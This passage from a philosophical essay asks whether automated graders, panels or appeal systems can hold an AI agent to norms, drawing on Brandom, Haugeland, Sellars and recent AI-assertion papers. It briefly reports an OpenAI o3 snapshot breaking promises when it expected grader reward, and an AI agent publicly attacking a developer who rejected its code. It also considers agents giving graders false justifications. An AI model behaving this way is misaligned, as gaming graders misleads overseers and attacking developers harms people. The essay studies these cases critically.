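Köster and Joel Leibo, who worked on both experiments, have since helped develop a general theory of what norms are. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) follows Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. It defines a sanction as anything someone says or does that conveys social approval or disapproval. In this theory, a behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, among people in general.

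Suppose people on a station escalator stand on the right and tut at anyone who stands on the left. They tut because people there have always tutted. Standing on the right is therefore a norm, even if nobody has written it down. Two friends who take turns paying for dinner have an understanding, but it isn't a norm in this sense because strangers don't enforce it.

The earlier experiments treated sanctions as gains and losses of points. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, object that researchers have to choose the point values and that small changes in them can alter the result. In their theory, people in effect ask how someone like them behaves in a similar situation, rather than calculating rewards. They answer by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text.

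This theory starts from adults who have already absorbed a culture, and it explains little about how culture began or how infants acquire it. But it suggests why language models have an advantage over the berry-gathering agents. In an example from the 2024 paper, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Designers once expected to have to spell out such exceptions, but a language model has already learned from text that phones usually belong to someone, without anyone correcting it about phones.

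Wynn and colleagues tested the cases where this advantage disappears, since a model could not have learned from its training to write "drendal". Completing a pattern may even be part of the difficulty. A newcomer that predicts what a group member would write next has as much reason to include the star as the lightning emoji. To tell the two apart, it has to learn the pattern in the group's refusals as well as in the members' messages.

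If the definition is right, the existence claim is true of the norms it covers, because a pattern of sanctioning needs people to do the sanctioning. But the definition makes norms a kind of regularity, and Brandom thinks they can't be explained that way. In his story of the hut, a guard may beat someone who has the right leaf. Leibo and colleagues can reply that this beating breaks with convention and that others may conventionally disapprove of it. The reply explains how one guard can be wrong, but not how everyone could be. Under the definition, if all the travellers at the station tut at people who stand on the left, they can't be mistaken about where one ought to stand.

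That seems right for escalators but is harder to accept for standards of reasoning, which Leibo and colleagues also explain as norms that vary between cultures. If Haugeland's chemists all weigh their flasks warm, the theory has no standard by which they could all be wrong. Leibo and colleagues hold that a theory can only be judged by its usefulness, and theirs may be useful for predicting what people will approve of even if it can't account for such shared mistakes.

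### Codes that nobody enforces

Some conventions arise without punishment. In a game that David Lewis described in 1969, a sender sees the state of the world and gives a signal, and a receiver responds with an action. Both win if the action suits the state. Any code works as long as they share it. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) recounts how Brian Skyrms later showed that evolution or simple reinforcement can produce such codes without prior agreement.

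In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on a game of this kind. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, which it saw only at the start. To earn the full reward, it had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. At each of ten steps, it could send one of six tokens or stay silent. The tokens had no meaning at first, and the agents had never seen any human language.

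After training, messages raised the agents' accuracy on the partner-dependent action from 33% (chance) to 91%. The researchers trained ten pairs separately, and no two pairs developed the same code. When agents from different pairs played together, messages didn't help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made performance worse because the receiver linked a token to the wrong state.

The agents also learned to repair messages. Each one received an echo of its last message, but the program sometimes replaced the echo with a random token. After a wrong echo, senders were more likely to speak again, and this made their partners more accurate. Agents that received echoes from a different game learned to ignore them. A sender compared the echo with a message it had learned to choose itself, unlike an air-conditioning system, whose target temperature somebody sets.

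Wu and Xiao describe the code as a language game, Wittgenstein's term for a use of language that belongs to a shared activity. They argue that the reward makes it possible to distinguish correct uses of a token from incorrect ones, because anyone can see whether the partner succeeds. They leave open whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave as it requires, since they think the facts about the agents are the same either way.

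But the reward shows only that a pair has failed, not which agent misused a token. Pettit's hunters are in the same position when they disagree about a "tigroo" and give up the hunt. The repairs don't fill this gap, because they deal with messages that went wrong in transmission, as when you repeat yourself on a bad phone line, rather than with the use of a wrong word. Neither agent can treat its partner's use of a token as a mistake and tell it so.

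Agents can coordinate without understanding each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents in separate environments played a signalling game in which they shared only the signal and the reward. A signal could therefore lead to the right action even if the two agents connected it to different things.

If these codes are norms, the learning claim is false, because the agents learned them without correcting each other. The existence claim could still be true, since each code needs at least two agents to sustain it. If the codes are only useful regularities, they are no evidence against either claim.

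Language models can develop conventions as well. *GlossoGen* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which models passed on artificial languages through rounds of a game where one player describes an item and another picks it out. The languages became more structured, and those that were easy to learn tended to survive. Unlike Wu and Xiao's agents, these models had already learned human languages, so they may have got the idea of structure from those.

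### Are scripted enforcers a community?

The two members in the discussion experiment seem like a community in that they share a rule, use it with each other and exclude a newcomer who breaks it. But members of a community in the philosophers' sense must also be open to assessment themselves. These two always follow the rule, so neither ever has to answer to the other. The newcomer can't ask what it did wrong or argue for an exception.

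The members don't really decide whom to exclude, either. Wynn and colleagues gave them the rule, and a check on whether the newcomer's message satisfies the norm determines whether the newcomer receives the members' answers or a refusal. A nightclub bouncer may also have had no say in the dress code he enforces, but a manager can tell him that he was wrong to turn away a man in black trainers, and the bouncer can argue back.

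The group therefore works like a grader with several parts, and the newcomer learns less from a refusal than it would from most scores. Unlike a score, exclusion also deprives the newcomer of reasons it could have used. This gives the newcomer a motive to learn the rule, but it could follow the rule only to get something in return, without treating the rule as a standard.

On a less demanding view of norms, the members might still have one. Heyes distinguishes three kinds of normative behaviour: complying, enforcing, and commenting on what others do. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses which of these are necessary. If complying with what one has learned from others were enough, fruit flies might have norms, since females that watch other females mate come to prefer males of the same colour as those females' mates. The scripted members comply and enforce, but "No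 response." isn't a comment. The researchers could have told them to write "Your behaviour is inappropriate", but a member following that script would no more be criticising anyone than a parrot trained to say "wrong" would be.

The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained are closer to a community. Nobody chose their norms for them, and each agent could punish the others and be punished by them. But they couldn't give reasons, and their designers had built in a motivation to punish whatever the group punished. Haugeland thought that a group can discover a mistake it shares only if somebody insists on a standard that everyone else has given up. An agent with that built-in motivation always has a reason not to insist on such a standard.

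## Could an automated grader, however rich, hold a learner to account?

A programmer whose colleague rejects her code can ask him why, and next month she may reject his. An AI agent in training usually gets only a score. The argument that this difference matters has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold a learner to a norm, you must answer for your own judgements under that norm.
2. An automated grader issues scores but doesn't answer for them to anyone in the exchange.
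3. So an automated grader can shape what a learner does, but it can't hold the learner to a norm.

The requirement that judges answer for their judgements comes from Brandom. In his example, the guards at the hut can beat the wrong person and be told so by the others. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply his idea to claims. They argue that your agreement lends authority to what I say only if I accept that you were entitled to disagree.

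If a judge must answer to the learner, nobody can hold a one-year-old to a norm, because she can't yet question her parents' corrections. It is more plausible that a judge need only answer to someone. Her parents then qualify, since a grandmother can tell them they are being too strict. But this makes the argument against automated graders harder to complete, because engineers check those too. A defender of the argument can reply that engineers correct a grader the way an owner repairs a slow clock. They don't ask it for reasons, and if customers complain about the scores, the engineers have to answer.

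The conclusion also covers only whether a grader can hold a learner to a norm. Showing that graders can't teach norms would require the learning claim, that norms can't be learned without a community that holds the learner accountable.

### Six graders and one function

Suppose an agent working on an online shop writes a function that charges a customer's card and records the order. Reviewers usually want a function to do one job, but here the two steps must never run separately. The junior programmer defended her function in the same way, and her colleague withdrew his request.

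The table describes six graders, each keeping the features of the one above it. Sellars wanted trainers who act on rules and pupils who learn to criticise. Brandom wanted judgements that others can challenge and, in his later work, parties who recognise each other's authority. Haugeland wanted somebody to insist on the standard even when nobody else does.

| Grader | Sellars | Brandom | Haugeland |
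|---|---|---|---|
| Runs tests | Reinforces a pattern that a programmer had in mind | Not met | Not met |
| Scores against a rubric | Reinforces a wider pattern | Not met | Not met |
| Gives reasons | Lets the learner connect a verdict with other claims and with what to do next | Half met: gives reasons but doesn't listen to any | Not met |
| Takes appeals | Lets the learner practise criticism | The learner can challenge verdicts | The grader can recheck its work |
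| Is a panel | Trainers criticise each other | Other judges can challenge verdicts too | Met only if a member would hold out against the rest |
| Accepts correction from the learner | The learner can train its trainers | Each side has some authority over the other | Met only if one side would insist at a cost to itself |

If an agent's function passes its tests, the grader scores it 1, even if the agent pasted the same twenty lines into three files. If the programmer who wrote the tests made a mistake about rounding, correct code scores 0, the agent learns to round wrongly, and nobody in the exchange can point out the mistake.

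A rubric comes closer to what code reviewers care about, but it still doesn't let the agent respond. If a grading model deducts 0.2 because a function does two jobs, the agent becomes more likely to split functions, even ones that should stay whole. The grader may also explain that each job should be easy to change separately, but the agent has no way to dispute that reason. Similarly, a swimming pool sign that says "No running, the floor is wet" gives a reason, but swimmers can't argue with the sign.

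Once the grader takes appeals, the agent can reply that a crash between the two steps would leave a customer charged for an order that nobody recorded. The grader restores the 0.2. This looks like Ana answering Ben's challenge about the last train. But if the final score drives the training, the training also reinforces the way the agent argued. It would reinforce a false story about crashes as strongly as a true one, as long as the story convinced the grader. A colleague who caught the junior programmer in such a story would believe her less next time. A grader could similarly keep a record of the agent's false stories, if it could detect them.

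The grader's own reversals may also be superficial. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tested this in November 2025 by asking a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban, partly because such companions give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies showed they made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with what it had said and weaken the case against a ban, but it kept to phrases like "if the data showed" and never took back its claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that it described a revision more than it made one. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one short exchange with a model that is now old, and the model's caution was reasonable given that it had no studies in front of it. Still, a learner's appeal fails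 if the grader agrees that an objection would change its view but leaves the score unchanged.

A panel of graders reduces the influence of one grader's quirks. If its members count as participants, they also form a community. But three copies of one model may all overlook the same risk, and under majority rule a single member that notices it will be outvoted. The panel needs some way to find out that it is wrong. It could borrow Patel and colleagues' method and have another agent build on code that the panel has approved. If that agent keeps failing, the result conflicts with the panel's verdict. A panel committed in Haugeland's sense would then look for its mistake rather than merely average the new result with its old scores.

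With the last grader, the agent's successful objections change how the panel judges from then on. The agent can also point out faults that the panel missed, including faults in the agent's own code. The junior programmer has the same kind of influence when she reviews her colleague's work. But an agent that has learned to write whatever scores well may correct the panel only in its own favour. An agent that sometimes argued for a lower score would be more convincing, unless its training had rewarded it for doing so.

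### Can models object to the principles they are trained on?

Anthropic has taken a limited step towards this last arrangement. It asks Claude models for comments on the constitution it uses to train them. In the January 2026 version, the company promises to explain its reasoning, develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and work with Claude to update the norms. It credits several Claude models with comments on drafts and some first-draft text.

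The effect of models' objections on Anthropic's constitution is hard to judge, because the document doesn't identify a principle that Anthropic changed after a model objected. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. An objection would be more informative, since the training makes Claude more likely to endorse the document.

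A model's comments on a draft of its principles mainly affect models that the company trains later. An apprentice whose complaint improves next year's course has likewise still helped decide how to teach the trade, but he could also argue with his instructor at the time. Asking a model about its principles between rounds of training doesn't let it object when a grader misapplies one.

### Passing on a norm without holding anyone to it

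The most practical reply to the argument is that a grader, like an examination, can pass on a norm without holding the learner to account. A learner driver can't argue with the computer that marks her theory test, but she still learns who gives way at a roundabout, because drivers, instructors and police sustain that norm and the test passes it on. Likewise, programmers sustain the norm of maintainable code, and a grader could pass it on to an agent.

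Even if an automated grader can't hold a learner to account, it may still be able to teach norms. A man who learned chess from an old manual learned the rules from something that can't be held accountable for its contents. A language model also comes to its training with a background, because it has already encountered many examples of people criticizing each other's conduct.

But examinations depend on people in other ways. If the answer key is wrong, candidates can complain to the board, which has to defend the question or change the marks. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's output gives anyone a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it. The person needn't know how the machine works, and the machine's good record may be reason enough to vouch for it, but she has to answer for relying on it. A company can vouch for its grader to the customers who will maintain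 the agent's code, but it doesn't normally do so to the agent.

Candidates can also memorise past papers and so learn the test instead of the norm. Other people often notice later if a driver has done this. Someone who passes the theory test and then pushes in at roundabouts will hear horns and may get a fine. Programmers can likewise reject an agent's code after training and tell it why, but the rejection usually doesn't change the model.

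Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* illustrates this with a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. When a user corrects it, it apologises and says Canberra. In a new conversation it may say Sydney again. Leighton takes this as evidence that the model adjusts to norms without owning its commitments. But a correction made in training does last, so forgetting between conversations can't be the whole difference between models and people. Another difference is that the lasting corrections a model gets in training typically come without reasons. Users give it reasons in conversation, but it doesn't retain them, whereas the junior programmer gets a reason and a lasting correction from the same remark by her colleague.

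### Is a penalty in training a sanction?

Philosophers have also asked whether anyone can hold a language model to account for what it says. The answer matters for both the agent and the richer graders, because they are all language models.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think models fine-tuned to be correct may meet the first condition but fail the second. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, a sanction on this view requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People already keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make the chatbot sensitive to their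 judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that current systems have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them.

They compare such a system to a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its accuracy and it responds to them, but nobody would call the button presses punishment.

A low score in training is a sanction in the broad sense, but not on Butlin and Viebahn's view, because it harms the agent no more than pressing the button harms the thermometer. The comparison fits some models better than others. A thermometer does nothing to avoid having its button pressed, whereas the late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 usually broke its promise when it believed the grader would reward this. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious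 or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. A model that plans around its scores might be said to care about them in a very thin sense. If that were enough, the models most open to sanction would be those that had learned to aim for high scores, and these are the least likely to have learned the norm.

It is also doubtful that losing credibility has to be bad for a speaker. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks can still tell his daughter where he hid the money. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is at least the kind of being for whom things can go badly.

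Brandom's internal sanctions, such as losing the right to attend a festival, don't require any suffering. A company could respond to tangled code from an agent by withdrawing its permission to change the shared code without review. Whether this is an internal sanction or only a barrier, like a locked gate to a cow, depends on what people would think if the agent found a way round it. If they would see only a security fault for engineers to fix, the restriction is only a barrier, because the agent never had an entitlement to lose.

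In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that people's feedback during training determines which sentences a model ought to produce, and that negative feedback is a sanction of the kind Brandom describes. They extend this to training in which language models evaluate each other's outputs without people. On this view, even a fairly simple grader could hold a learner to a norm.

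But Brandom also requires that sanctions can be mistaken. Arai and Tsugawa point out that if raters consistently marked down a model's ethical answers, it would probably start to give unethical ones. If feedback is what makes an answer correct, those answers would then be correct, and the raters could not be wrong, just as guards could not be wrong if their beatings determined which entries were wrongful. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that the same practice can look like norm-following from inside and like a set of dispositions from outside. That may be true of human communities. To apply it here, they would have to show that the model is inside the practice, but they leave open what would qualify a language model as a rational agent.

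In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026), Sambrotta takes the opposite view, arguing that even a model that people could sanction would not be asserting anything unless it responded to norms of inference as norms. When people correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. Training corrects a model only in the sense of calibrating it, and the model learns which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta calls the model's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments.

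The description of what models learn fits their first stage of training, on ordinary text, better than it fits reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that score well whether or not they resemble what people usually write. It also doesn't explain how training on ethical advice improved Claude models' behaviour in very different dilemmas. Sambrotta's distinction between correcting and calibrating is more persuasive. A rater who prefers one answer to another needn't think the model has committed itself to anything, and her preference would change the model in the same way if she did.

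### Who answers for what a model says?

If a model can't answer for its words, perhaps somebody else does. Williams and Bayne describe an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. Although she does the talking, he is making the request. Nickel proposed in 2013 that people or companies similarly answer for a machine's words, if anyone does.

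Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that a company can answer for its chatbot in simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But Löhr imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. You tell it to turn the oven on at six and come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong and tell you the machine is still learning. Amazon would owe you something for a defective product, but this one isn't defective, and Amazon never told you dinner would be hot. Promises and statements create obligations to particular people, and here nobody seems to have the obligation to you. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or admit that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

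The second option may be less drastic than Löhr thinks. People say that a clock "says" ten past four without thinking that anyone owes them an apology when it's wrong. Löhr does describe well how an obligation can be owed to one person in particular. When a reviewer wrongly rejects the junior programmer's function, he owes an explanation to her as well as to the company. When a grader wrongly marks down an agent, the company may owe its customers a better grader, but few people would say that anyone owes the agent an explanation.

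*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) argues from this lack of obligation. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint activity, people who are shown respect owe it in return, and taking it without giving it is "mooching". If language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, so they must lack discursive respect. Because people pass on knowledge by asserting things cooperatively, Almotahari concludes that today's models can't assert.

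A code reviewer who works out what a programmer was trying to do before judging her code has discursive respect for her. A grader that only runs tests doesn't, but one that takes appeals is a harder case because it adjusts its verdicts to what the agent was trying to do. Almotahari defines respect by how someone deliberates and acts, so a sufficiently responsive model might meet the definition. The argument infers that models lack this respect from the premise that we owe them nothing, but someone who thinks a model has it can conclude instead that we owe the model something. The argument therefore depends on being more certain that we owe models nothing than that they lack the disposition.

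An incident in February 2026 shows what can happen when code review lacks this kind of relation. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports in *The bot that bit back* (2026) that an AI agent submitted code to an open-source project and had it rejected. The agent then published a personal attack on the developer who had blocked it. The junior programmer could do the same, but her colleagues could demand an explanation and an apology, and might stop working with her if they didn't get one. It would be easy to get an apology from the agent, but hard to know what it was worth. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots routinely produce apologies because people write them, and they doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can take responsibility. The developer would have to judge the apology by whether the agent responded differently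 to its next rejection.

### Does the argument hold only by definition?

A grader that the agent can correct is a problem for the premise that graders answer to no one in the exchange. A defender can say that such a grader is really a participant. But then the claim that no automated grader can hold a learner to account is true only by definition, because anything that could do so would no longer count as a grader. The argument would still be useful as a list of what ordinary graders lack, but it would not show that a machine couldn't supply it.

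Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a reason to exclude machines that doesn't depend on the word "grader". Fenoglio argues that when people talk with language models, only the people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable, and a model's output has standing only if people take it up. Greater capability would not change this, because being accountable is a position within a practice, not an ability, so no behaviour could show that a model is accountable. Fenoglio says the same of models that talk to each other, which means that the verdicts of a panel of models would have no standing until a person acted on them. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position, but denies that a machine could take it up from its own side.

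Leighton objects to theories of language that exclude models "by definitional fiat" even though they already take part in coordination and respond to correction. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, goes further and holds that an AI system belongs among those who deal in reasons if it can play the game of giving and asking for them. On this view that ability is enough, so the last grader and its learner could hold each other to account. Leighton stops short of that, arguing that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible under them, because they don't recognise their claims as commitments that bind them. This is meant to be a difference in kind, but Leighton's evidence for it is behaviour, such as reaching opposite conclusions in two conversations without any pressure to reconcile them. A model that did reconcile them would at least weaken the case.

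Fenoglio is right that skill alone doesn't create a position. Someone who knows the law better than any judge still can't pass sentence. But people can't make just anything accountable by agreeing to treat it that way. A family that agreed to hold its thermometer responsible for bad readings wouldn't make the thermometer accountable. A two-year-old who is held responsible for snatching a toy can't fully answer for it yet, but she gradually learns to, partly because her family treats her as if she could. Williams and Bayne appeal to this stage of childhood when they suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", somewhere between noise and assertion. Sambrotta rejects the comparison because a child already partly grasps the norms that adults follow, whereas a model, on this view, responds to norms of a different kind.

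The child's case suggests that accountability requires both a position that others grant and an ability to live up to it. If so, the definition of a grader doesn't settle whether one could hold a learner to account. For the last grader to hold an agent to the norm of maintainable code, programmers would have to let its objections count against their own code as well as the agent's. The grader would also have to stand by its earlier concessions when a new case made them inconvenient.
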